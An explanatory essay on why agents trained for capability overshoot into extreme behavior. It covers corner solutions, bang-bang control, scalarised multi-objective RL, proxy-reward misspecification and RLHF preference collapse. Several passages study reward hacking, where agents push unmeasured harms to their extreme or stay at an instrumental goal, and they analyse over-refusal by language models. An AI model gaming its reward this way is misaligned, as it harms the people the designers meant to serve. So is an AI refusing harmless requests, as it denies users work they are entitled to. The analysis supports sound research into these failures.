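# Why agents tuned for capability overshoot into extremes, and how to aim for the middle

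## What it means for an agent to overshoot

Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes two versions of a program that races cars in the video game *Gran Turismo Sport*. One version crashed into its rivals to push them out of the way. The other, trained with very large penalties for collisions, pulled off to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone.

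Each had overshot, going past the right amount of a behavior, aggression in one case and caution in the other. Robots, game opponents and language models can overshoot too.

An agent is any system that chooses actions, such as a game character, a robot or a language model. Its policy is the rule, often a neural network, that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. Ten times a second, the racing agent GT Sophy chose how much to speed up or slow down and how far to steer (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022, *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*). A reward is a number that scores the immediate result of an action. GT Sophy's reward was positive for progress around the track and negative for hitting a wall. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error that makes rewarded behavior more likely. RL is meant to increase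 the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for a little less.

Designers often cannot measure what they want, so they reward a proxy, or measurable stand-in. Sony's team wanted a car that drove fairly by the standards of stewards, the human judges who hand out penalties in a race. The game reported when two cars touched but not who was at fault, so the team wrote rules to estimate blame. Stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies "much too aggressive".

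All of these agents are capability-tuned, meaning that someone trained them to raise a measured performance such as lap time, win rate or the share of test questions answered correctly. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, contrast a capability, which is what a system can do, with a propensity, which is what it tends to do. The two behave differently as they grow. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model success on a task that calls for a capability with a standard curve from educational testing:

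P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's level, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets the steepness, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. More capability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

The resulting curve is hill-shaped, and the constant A scales it so that its peak is 1. Success is likely when θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and becomes less likely as θ moves outside that range in either direction. The paper's example is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. On average, these are worth 10, 15 and 5 dollars. A reckless system takes the 1% chance, a paralyzed one takes the certain 10 dollars, and both do worse than a moderately risk-averse system.

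The limits l and u depend on the task. Suppose a system with a bias toward red has to pick the pot holding more money. If the red pot holds 100 dollars and the blue pot holds 101, the slightest bias makes the system choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds 200, the system can be much more biased and still choose correctly. It is less clear whether such tendencies add much to a forecast of a model's success. When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues added propensities to a predictor that already used capabilities, its predictions improved slightly on benchmarks it had not seen, but not reliably on those it had.

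### Putting a number on a behavior

To call an agent too aggressive, one needs a number for its aggression and a best value to compare it with. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) provides the number with a behavior measure, defined as any function m that takes a whole policy π and returns a single number, larger when the policy shows the behavior more strongly. The tailgating measure uses a fixed set of situations in which the car is close behind another. For each situation, it subtracts the probability that the policy slows down from 1, then averages the results. A policy that always slows down scores 0 and one that never does scores 1. The measure depends only on the policy's action probabilities, so computing it doesn't require running the car.

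Let m be a measure of a policy's behavior, such as its aggression, and let B be the value of m that would best serve the designer's purpose. A policy π overshoots toward the high end if m(π) > B (too aggressive) and toward the low end if m(π) < B (too timid).

B has to come from the designer's purpose, not from the reward. Rachum and colleagues trained an agent on a simulated highway with a reward for speed, a smaller one for keeping right and a penalty for collisions. The agent first learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival score rose from 0.04 to 0.85. Then it learned to speed up. It crashed more often, but its total reward rose because the extra reward for speed outweighed the extra penalties. Anyone who wanted the agent to avoid crashes would call this overshoot. If B were the level that earned the most reward, an agent that had maximized its reward could never overshoot.

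This definition has two weaknesses. First, B may be hard to determine. In racing, the nearest thing to it is the judgment of stewards, which is subjective and depends on context. Second, m may miss the behavior it is meant to capture. In an overtaking example from Rachum and colleagues, if m measures lane changes 20 meters behind the next car, a policy that changes lanes at 10 meters will get a misleadingly low score.

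### Three meanings of "extreme"

People call an agent extreme for at least three reasons. Its action may lie at the edge of the available range, like full throttle or full braking. Its policy may be deterministic, so that it always does the same thing in the same situation. Or its policy may be insensitive, responding the same way to different situations.

The first two are different but easy to confuse, because a policy that has settled on one action sounds as if it must have settled on an extreme one. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) shows why a best policy can be deterministic. The argument covers an agent that acts once, in an environment it cannot change, and wants the highest expected utility (the average of a score for how good the outcome is). If the agent picks at random among several actions, its expected utility is a weighted average of theirs,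 which cannot exceed the highest of them. So the agent loses nothing by always taking the best action for what it has observed.

A deterministic policy can still choose moderate actions. Suppose braking strength runs from 0 to 1, and the utility of braking with strength x behind a gently slowing car is −(x − 0.4)². The best policy always brakes at 0.4, well away from either extreme. GT Sophy's controls were also continuous, so a fixed response to a bend could be a slight turn of the wheel.

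Determinism and insensitivity come apart as well. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied the reasoning that language-model agents write out before they act, and split its variety into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z), the total variety of the reasoning Z, is the sum of two parts. H(Z | X) is the variety that remains when the input X stays the same, and it is zero for a deterministic policy. I(X; Z) is the part that depends on the input, and it is zero for a policy that ignores the input. Wang and colleagues found that training can reduce the dependence on the input while the variety within each input stays high, so the model produces varied text that would fit any problem equally well. Their estimate of input dependence correlated at 0.39 with final task performance, while the usual measures of variety had slightly negative correlations. They studied written reasoning,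 but the same arithmetic applies to actions.

An average can hide a lot. In a toy example, a car encounters a clear road, where the right braking strength is 0, as often as it encounters a child in the road, where the right strength is 1.

| Policy | Clear road | Child ahead | Average braking | Cases wrong | Variety within a situation | Dependence on the situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | all | 0 bits | 0 bits |
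| Coin flip | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | half | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Fitted | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | none | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Reversed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | all | 0 bits | 1 bit |

All four policies brake at 0.5 on average, which is the best average, but the only one that never brakes at an extreme is wrong every time. Sensitivity is not a virtue in itself, since the reversed policy distinguishes the two situations perfectly and does the wrong thing in both.

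### Hard cases

A case similar to the child example in the table happened in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. A 9-year-old came out between stopped cars near a school into the path of a driverless Waymo car traveling at 17 mph, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car braked but still struck the child, who reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at contact below 6 mph and estimates, using the company's own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

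Hard braking was extreme but, at that moment, surely right. Still, the car may not have been cautious enough a few seconds earlier. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, said it would examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026). A policy can respond correctly to an emergency that a gentler choice earlier might have prevented or made less severe.

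The same action can also be wrong. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) links four collisions, three of them with injuries, to cars from Zoox, another robotaxi company. Zoox conceded in its recall notice that its software may have wrongly anticipated a collision and "braked unnecessarily hard". Investigators worked from a list of hard-braking events that met thresholds such as a given rate of deceleration. A count of such events is a usable measure of behavior, but Waymo's stop and Zoox's stops would count the same, because only the situation distinguishes them.

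Suppose a language model refuses a random half of all requests, and let h be the share of requests it should refuse. It wrongly accepts half of those and wrongly refuses half of the others, so its error rate is h/2 + (1 − h)/2, which is one half for any h. If h is 50%, the model's overall refusal rate equals B, so by that measure it does not overshoot.

The remedy is to narrow the measure to certain situations, which the definition allows. On harmless requests, the best refusal rate is 0 and the model's is 0.5, so it overshoots toward refusal (over-refusal). On harmful requests, the best rate is 1 and the model's is still 0.5, so it overshoots toward compliance. A test needs both kinds of request to reveal both problems. Romero and colleagues built their bank of 8,376 test items along similar lines. Each item detects a lapse toward only one end of a propensity, and the two ends have equal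 numbers of items.

Behavior is calibrated when its strength fits each situation. Write b(s) for the strength of the agent's behavior in situation s and r(s) for the right strength there. An agent is moderate on average when the mean of b(s) − r(s) is near zero. It is calibrated when the mean of |b(s) − r(s)| is near zero, which is much harder to achieve because excesses and shortfalls cancel out in the first mean but not in the second. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make a related criticism of existing propensity tests, which often reduce behavior to one summary score that shifts with the mix of situations in the test. In their hill-shaped model, if one task needs θ below 0 and another needs it above 2, no single fixed level will do well on both.

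Some faults, however, don't show up in individual cases. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that plays the same song, Europe's *The Final Countdown*, for 10% of all queries. Any one of those plays might be reasonable, but the song plays too often. For this kind of behavior, the overall rate is the right thing to measure.

### Calibrated confidence is something else

In forecasting and machine learning, "calibrated" usually means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the standard example that it rains on 60% of the days when a calibrated forecaster predicts a 60% chance of rain. Calibration in this sense guarantees little about behavior.

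A forecaster who always announces the long-run average is perfectly calibrated, as Gopalan and Hu point out, and Simeone does too. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) gives the example of a constant 50% forecast in a place where it rains on half of all days. In Gopalan and Hu's umbrella problem, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and going without one on a wet day incurs a loss of 0.9. Carrying the umbrella therefore minimizes expected loss whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone who relies on the constant 50% forecast will carry an umbrella every day, whatever the weather, even though the forecast is calibrated. A forecaster who could see tomorrow's weather would avoid the 0.1 loss on every dry day.

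Calibrated behavior does not require stated probabilities either. The fitted policy in the table has none, and it brakes correctly every time.

### Candidate causes

Overshoot could have three causes. First, the objective may favor an extreme, with the reward, or the proxy behind it, highest at one end of the range. Second, the learning process might push a policy to one end even when the objective barely favors that end over the middle. Third, the agent may be unable to tell situations apart. If a harmful request and a harmless one look the same to a model, it has to treat them the same way, and whatever it does will be wrong for one of them. Rachum and colleagues similarly ask whether failures in general come from missing information, situations unlike those in training, or incentives. The causes can also occur together, and all three could contribute when a car pulls over to let everyone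 pass.

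## Why maximizing a reward often selects an end point

Suppose a racing agent has a single decision to make, which is how hard to press the car it wants to pass. Call the answer a, a number from 0 (keep well clear) to 1 (force the other car off its line). Pressing earns the agent v·a in reward for progress and costs it c·a in expected penalties, so its total is

va − ca = (v − c)a

When v is larger than c, every increase in a raises the total, so the best a is 1. When v is smaller than c, the best a is 0. When v equals c, every value of a gives the same total, so no values of v and c make 0.5 the single best choice. If c is 2 and v rises from 1.99 to 2.01, the best a jumps from 0 to 1.

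If an agent maximizes a reward that is linear in the behavior (each extra unit adds the same amount), and the behavior has a limited range, then the best choice is at an edge of that range. This is called an end-point optimum or, in economics, a corner solution. A best choice strictly inside the range is an interior optimum. The reward doesn't have to be linear to produce an end-point optimum. A reward that rises across the whole range also peaks at the top of the range, and one that falls and then rises peaks at one end or the other.

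This is a problem for a designer who wants to make a pushy agent slightly more polite. If she raises the penalty c in small steps, the agent's behavior will stay the same for a while, and then the agent will stop pressing people entirely.

To get a middle, the reward has to curve. Subtract a further cost of k·a²/2, which grows faster the harder the agent presses:

(v − c)a − ka²/2

The slope of this total is v − c − ka, which falls to zero at a = (v − c)/k. With v = 3, c = 2 and k = 2, the best level is 0.5. With k = 0.5, the formula gives 2, which is outside the range. The total is still rising at a = 1, so the agent again chooses that end point. An interior optimum exists only if v − c is between 0 and k. If k is 0.1 and c is 2, v must be between 2 and 2.1, and a designer tuning v by hand would probably mistake the agent's shift from 0 to 1 for a jump.

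Some objectives are linear even if nobody intended them to be. If a language model refuses a request with probability p and otherwise complies, its expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards for refusing and complying, so it is linear in p. The best p is then 0 or 1, unless training adds a curved term such as a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving its probabilities away from the base model's. An extreme may be right for a single request. But suppose the model cannot tell harmless requests from harmful ones, 60% of requests are harmless, and each correct decision gets a reward of 1. Complying with everything gives an average reward of 0.6, refusing everything gives 0.4, and any mixture falls in between. The best policy is to comply every time, even though this is wrong for all the harmful requests.

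### Bang-bang control

Control theorists found the same result in the 1950s when they studied machines that had to reach a target in the shortest possible time. A control signal is bang-bang if it is always at one of its limits. For example, the fastest way to bring a frictionless cart to a stop at a marked spot is to use full thrust toward the spot and then, at the right moment, full thrust the other way, because gentler thrust at any point would take longer.

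Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, set out why this happens. Let s be the state of the machine (its position and speed, for instance) and a the control, between −1 and 1. The state changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)a, so the control enters the dynamics linearly. The machine collects a reward r(s) that depends on its state and pays a cost C(a) for using the control. According to Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem of optimal control, the best control at each moment maximizes

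r(s) − C(a) + p·(f(s) + g(s)a)

where p measures how much a small change in the state now is worth in later reward. Only two terms involve a. Writing σ for p·g(s), the machine has to maximize σa − C(a). This is the racing example again, with σ as the current value of a little more thrust. If the control is free, the expression is a straight line in a, and the best a is 1 when σ is positive and −1 when it is negative. The control switches when σ changes sign.

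The shape of the cost decides whether anything else is possible:

| Value of thrust σ | Best a, no cost | Best a, cost \|a\| | Best a, cost a² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| −3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

When the cost is proportional to the size of the control, like a fuel bill, the optimum is to coast whenever thrust is worth less than the fuel and to use full thrust otherwise (bang-off-bang control). Only the squared cost gives intermediate values, and even then the control reaches its limit when σ is large enough. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) uses this classification to recommend choosing a neural network's output layer to suit the cost. When control is free, for example, the layer can output just the sign of σ.

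The theory has gaps. If σ stays at exactly zero for a while, the principle leaves a undetermined, and a controller confined to the extremes may have to flip between them very fast to imitate a middle value. The theory also assumes continuous time, whereas a real agent acts in steps and has to live with each extreme action until the next one. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) bounds what an agent can lose by using only extremes. The loss is at most

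L_f · L_V · C_u · K

Here K is the number of steps and C_u is the greatest distance from the ideal control to the nearest extreme. L_f measures how sharply the next state responds to the control, and L_V measures how sharply the value responds to the state. The bound is loose for most machines, but the paper gives an example of a bad case, a knife-edge mountain ridge where any full-strength move sends the walker over the side.

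Even where extremes are right, an agent must still choose the right one. Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, trained agents on the cart problem with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common RL algorithm. SAC passes its raw output through a squashing function that shrinks the learning signal near the limits, to about a fiftieth of its size at 99% thrust. Shamass suspected that this kept agents from using full thrust, and tried adding a term to cancel the shrinkage.

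The ordinary agents did nearly as well as the best possible controller without the extra term, averaging 31.6 steps against its 30.3. The agents with the extra term used at least 90% thrust on 99% of steps, but they reached the target from only 2% of starting points and averaged 195.5 steps in episodes that ended after 200. They had learned to use extreme thrust but not when to switch. The ordinary agents used at least 90% thrust on about a third of their steps, and using less on the others added little more than one step to their average. An objective can therefore be highest at an end point even when less extreme behavior scores almost as well.

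### Robots that need only the extremes

Shamass chose a problem with a known bang-bang solution. Seyde and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary robotics benchmarks also have bang-bang solutions, since practitioners had often noticed trained agents drifting to the limits of their controls. They used eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated bodies. Two tasks involve swinging a pole upright on a cart, and one involves spinning an object with a finger. In the other five, a cheetah, dog, humanoid, four-legged robot or two-legged walker must walk or run.

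Seyde and colleagues took four RL algorithms: PPO, SAC and MPO, which learned from readings of the body's state, and DreamerV2, which learned from images. Each normally draws its actions from a Gaussian, or bell curve, so any strength is possible. They replaced the bell curve with a weighted coin flip for each joint, between full force in one direction and full force in the other. The two versions had similar learning curves on most tasks. The coin-flip agents did worse with SAC on the cart tasks and with DreamerV2 on the finger task. They also lost reward on the cart task that penalizes control effort, because they could balance the pole but kept using full force to do it.

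To test whether agents prefer extremes when they are free to choose any action, Seyde and colleagues recorded 1,000 steps of action from trained Gaussian agents. On the finger, walker and four-legged tasks, these agents mostly chose values at or near the limits. On the cart, they used full force to swing the pole up and almost none to hold it there. The researchers also trained coin-flip agents, which can choose only the extremes, to copy Gaussian ones. The copies performed well on every task tested except the humanoid, so the Gaussian agents' intermediate actions can't have mattered much on those other tasks.

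The 2021 paper plots its scores as curves. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker, 2026) reruns the extremes-only versions of MPO and PPO on eight tasks from the same suite. It reports numerical scores for them and for its own agent, which can use up to nine levels of force per joint. The maximum return in this suite is 1,000.

| Task | Extremes only (MPO) | Extremes only (PPO) | Up to nine levels |
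|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 648 | 515 | 788 |
| Fish Swim | 485 | 193 | 715 |
| Hopper Hop | 203 | 27 | 257 |
| Quadruped Walk | 812 | 396 | 924 |
| Reacher Easy | 959 | 754 | 962 |
| Reacher Hard | 943 | no data | 951 |
| Walker Run | 738 | 258 | 713 |
| Walker Walk | 967 | 548 | 957 |

The extremes-only MPO agent was the best agent tested on both walker tasks and came within 1% of the nine-level agent on the reaching tasks, but it was well behind on the fish and the cheetah. Those gaps can't be attributed simply to using only extremes, because the nine-level agent also learns by a different method and the comparison includes no Gaussian MPO or PPO agent. The choice of algorithm clearly matters a great deal, since PPO trails far behind MPO under the same restriction.

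*Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2022) reported that a much simpler learner matched leading methods when it chose only between extremes or, in some versions, between the extremes and zero. But when Nooranbakht and colleagues ran the version with zero, it scored 172 on Cheetah Run and never more than 389 on any task. This is weak evidence against the earlier claim, because they updated the network only once every eight steps and didn't investigate the failure, but it does suggest the result is fragile.

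Nooranbakht and colleagues also found that their agent's estimated values for the nine force levels typically differed by only 0.5% to 2.9%. That looks like the nearly flat objective of the cart problem. However, they averaged each estimate over many states. If full forward force is excellent in one state and terrible in another, its average value can be close to that of no force. The averages therefore don't show how much an agent gains by going to the limit in any particular state.

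Seyde and colleagues suggest that simulated animals may tolerate such crude control because a heavy body smooths out the jumps in the force applied to it. The extremes-only agents coped about as well as Gaussian ones when the team altered masses, limb lengths and friction, or made the sensors noisy, slow or unreliable. Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2024), in *Growing Q-Networks*, found a limit to this when they controlled a robot arm's velocity directly. Velocity commands get less smoothing than forces, and the agent did well only after it moved from the two extremes to finer levels.

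Constantly switching between full forces wastes a real robot's energy and wears out its hardware. The usual remedy is an action penalty, often the squared one from the table of controls. In the 2021 experiments, it made the Gaussian agents' movements smaller and smoother. According to the project page for *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, the walker found another gait that did almost as well on the original reward, while the four-legged robot lost some running performance but used less effort. The penalty didn't make either agent much more robust.

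The action penalty did more harm when rewards were rare. On versions of the cart, walker and four-legged tasks that gave no reward until the agent was already doing fairly well, Gaussian agents with an action penalty earned returns of about 0, because they learned to limit their actions before they discovered the reward. Agents restricted to full force solved the tasks, because they couldn't reduce the penalty by holding still. The method in the 2024 paper avoids this problem by starting with two extreme levels of force and adding finer ones during training. Its agents moved more smoothly under action penalties and lost little performance on the original task.

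### Two goals in one weighted sum

An action penalty makes the reward a weighted sum of two goals, task performance and gentleness. Sometimes a compromise between the two does not maximize this sum at any choice of weight.

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a crowded lobby. The designer scores each way of crossing from 0 to 10 for progress and for courtesy, and weights progress by w and courtesy by 1 − w.

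| Option | Progress | Courtesy | Sum at w = 0.3 | Sum at w = 0.5 | Sum at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push through | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Thread slowly | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait for a gap | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Threading slowly scores 4 at every weight, while the better of waiting and pushing always scores at least 5. As w passes 0.5, the robot switches from waiting to pushing. Threading is still a compromise, since neither of the other options beats it on both goals. If it had scored 6 on each goal, the robot would have chosen it for every w between 0.4 and 0.6.

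The Pareto front, or trade-off curve, is the set of options that no alternative can improve on for one goal without losing on another. On a graph with progress on one axis and courtesy on the other, the weights set the slope of a straight line, and maximizing the weighted sum slides that line outward until it touches the last available option. If the front bulges outward (a convex front), the line can reach any part of it, but it misses options in a dent, such as threading at (4, 4). *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explains geometrically why weighted sums reach every part of a front only if it is convex.

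They also explained why evenly spaced weights tend to give unevenly spaced compromises, even on a convex front. Each weight selects the point where the curve has a matching slope. An almost straight curve has nearly the same slope throughout, so a small range of weights covers nearly all of it. This happened to the racing agent at k = 0.1, when every intermediate level of pressing lay between v = 2 and v = 2.1.

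Still, if the robot pushes through on half of its trips and waits on the other half, it averages 5 for progress and 5 for courtesy, which beats threading on both. That should satisfy a designer who cares only about totals, but not one who cares about each trip, because on any given trip the robot either shoves people or stands still.

Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) brought the problem into RL in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*. They argued that a learner should produce a set of policies spread along the front, and supplied three test problems with known fronts. In one that has become a standard test, Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine can go for any of ten treasures, and the more valuable ones are farther away. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe its front as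 entirely concave, so maximizing a weighted sum of treasure and travel time should select either the nearest treasure or the farthest.

Van Moffaert and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a Chebyshev function. It measures how far each option falls short of an ideal point, which has the best score on every goal, and the learner picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. In the lobby, the ideal point is (10, 10). With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 5 for pushing, 5 for waiting and 3 for threading, so the learner picks threading. On Deep Sea Treasure, the Chebyshev learner's policies covered an average area of 938 under the front, compared with 762 for the weighted sum.

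A later comparison, Shah and Jeewa's *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), is less encouraging. With weights tried in steps of 0.1, the two functions ended with similar coverage on a concave version of the treasure task. Results depended heavily on the environment and the shape of the front. The learners often lost good solutions found earlier in training and tended to favor particular regions of the front. A scoring rule that can in principle select a compromise therefore still needs a learning process that finds the compromise and keeps it.

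### What the reward leaves out

Adjusting weights can help only with goals that appear in the reward. Suppose the true value of a behavior is a − a², where a is the benefit, ranging from 0 to 1, and a² is a harm that nobody measures. True value peaks at 0.25, when a = 0.5. If the designer rewards only the benefit, the reward is highest at a = 1, where the true value is 0, the same as if the agent had done nothing.

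The proxy and the true value rise together until a reaches 0.5. Anyone who tests the proxy on a timid early version of the agent will conclude that it works, which is true for that version.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) generalizes this. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those, and the robot increases the proxy's value as far as it can.

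Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little, spend the freed resources on something in the proxy and score higher, so the state would not have been final. This is an end-point optimum in many dimensions at once. They note that this outcome need not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable.

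The second theorem gives the condition under which optimizing the proxy will be a disaster. For any level of utility, however low, optimizing the proxy will eventually leave the person at or below that level if at least one missing attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy of the kind described if, and only if, the set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as any given level is closed and bounded. Loosely, going too far in any direction must lead to something either impossible or bad.

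The paper's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement ends up with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it began, whichever two attributes the system optimizes.

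The theorems depend on the missing attributes competing for resources with the measured ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the robot can hold the missing attributes constant, every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. The theorems assume that optimization runs to completion, but a real training run stops at some point. How far it can safely go is an empirical question, usually discussed as reward overoptimization. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) credits a 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues with studying what happens as optimization pressure on a proxy increases.

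Later theoretical work has studied how small an error in the proxy can be and still do serious damage. In the central example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the designer's proxy gives a little reward for reaching an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step toward the real goal. The agent can then earn the most proxy reward by staying at that step forever. The paper explains this geometrically. Average reward is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by the share of time spent there, so it is linear in those shares. A slight change in the rewards can therefore move the best division of time from one corner of the set of possible divisions to a distant one, much as the racing agent's best a jumped when v passed c.

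*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any misspecification, however small, leaves room for some catastrophic proxy. But it notes that the proxy in its proof is unnatural and that plenty of imperfect proxies are harmless. These results seem to show that a nearly correct reward doesn't guarantee nearly correct behavior. They don't establish how often a sensible designer's small mistakes turn out badly.

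### Diminishing returns

Real objectives are rarely linear. A driver's tenth overtaking move matters less than the first, and a robot that already gives people two meters of space gains little by giving them three. When benefits shrink and drawbacks don't, more eventually stops being worth it, and the best choice lies between the ends of the range. The original argument's assumption of linearity fails in these cases, so maximizing over a bounded range selects an end point only if the reward has the right shape.

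This is a good reply for many tasks, and balancing a pole on a cart is a clear example. An agent trained with a squared penalty on effort used very little force when the pole was near upright.

But the diminishing returns have to be in the reward that the agent maximizes. If they exist only in what the designer wants, they make things worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show this with a quantity they call sensitivity, the utility gained from an attribute per unit of resources used on it. Suppose that sensitivity falls toward zero as each attribute grows, that utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that the resources needed for an extra unit never become negligible. These conditions guarantee the disaster in their second theorem. The robot keeps adding to attributes the person has nearly stopped caring about, using resources taken from attributes that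 have become very valuable to the person.

The quantity being penalized also matters. Suppose a designer wants a language model to refuse less often and puts a squared penalty on its overall refusal rate. With the numbers from the racing example, v = 3, c = 2 and k = 2, the best rate is 0.5. A model can reach this interior optimum by refusing a random half of all requests just as well as by refusing the right half. If the penalty instead applies to the strength of a behavior in each situation, as with braking or steering, the best level is (v − c)/k, with v and c specific to that situation. The response then grows with the need for it, provided the agent can tell what situation it is in.

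## How training turns a slight preference into a near-certainty

Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer to a question and 49% prefer another. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show how a language model can end up giving the first answer every time.

RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from their choices to give each response a score, and RL trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. Reward models usually assume that the chance of people preferring response 1 to response 2 is

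P(1 over 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. A split of 51 to 49 then means a gap in reward of ln(51/49), or about 0.04. The reward model has done nothing wrong here, since it has recorded the split exactly. But the language model's expected reward is linear in its own probabilities, so training that maximizes reward and nothing else turns 51 to 49 into 100 to 0, an end-point optimum. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse.

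### What the KL penalty does

In practice, RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, so the policy π maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is a response, π₀ is the base model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response and positive otherwise.

The best policy has an exact formula. Dividing the objective by β doesn't change which policy is best, and r(y)/β is the same as ln exp(r(y)/β), so the objective becomes the average over π of

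ln( π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) )

Let Z be the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and let p(y) be π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, which makes the p(y) add up to 1. The objective is then ln Z − KL(π ‖ p). The policy has no effect on Z, and the KL term is smallest, at zero, when π equals p. So the best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The formula multiplies each response's base probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains that direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the reward model, starts from the same formula.

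With two responses, the formula multiplies the odds of the preferred one by exp(gap/β). For the gap of 0.04, its final probability is:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Base model at 50% | Base model at 10% | Base model at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 51% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.49 | 60% | 14% | 93% |
| 0.01 | 54.6 | 98% | 86% | 99.8% |

The penalty keeps the optimum short of the extreme, but the optimum can still be very close to it, and stronger preferences push it closer. At β = 0.1, a 70% preference for one option leads the trained model to choose that option more than 99% of the time, even if the base model was evenly split.

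Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every reward r has the same effect as halving β. Xiao and colleagues point out that this can be useful when the reward model is wrong, since β can correct the scale of its scores.

The table also shows a distortion that a small β doesn't cause. At β = 1, a base model that gives the preferred response a probability of only 10% still gives it about 10% after training. If the base model starts at 0% or 100%, no reward can change that probability. Stopping training early doesn't fix this, because the target is wrong. Xiao and colleagues prove that replacing the KL penalty with others from the same broad family doesn't fix it either.

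They also found that base models often start near the extremes. When they generated pairs of responses to the same prompt with Llama-2-7B, a small open model, one response often had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that length is partly responsible. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so a long response is usually far less probable than a short one. This makes the finding hard to interpret, since one response may be more probable than another because it is shorter, and not because of the opinion it expresses.

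### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues' repair, preference matching, drops the base model from the penalty and maximizes

E[r(y) − ln π(y)]

The second term is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. This is the earlier problem with β = 1 and a base model that gives every response equal probability, so the best policy has probabilities proportional to exp(r(y)). The reward model uses the same rule to turn rewards into preferences, so a split of 51 to 49 stays 51 to 49. They prove that no other penalty based on a response's probability achieves this, except those that differ only by terms that don't affect the optimum.

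The plain version didn't work well on real text. With OPT-1.3B, another small model, perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is, token by token) was about 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. One reply from Llama-2-7B repeated the word "thank" over and over. The new term rewards the model for spreading probability over possible strings of tokens, almost all of which are nonsense that the reward model has little basis for scoring.

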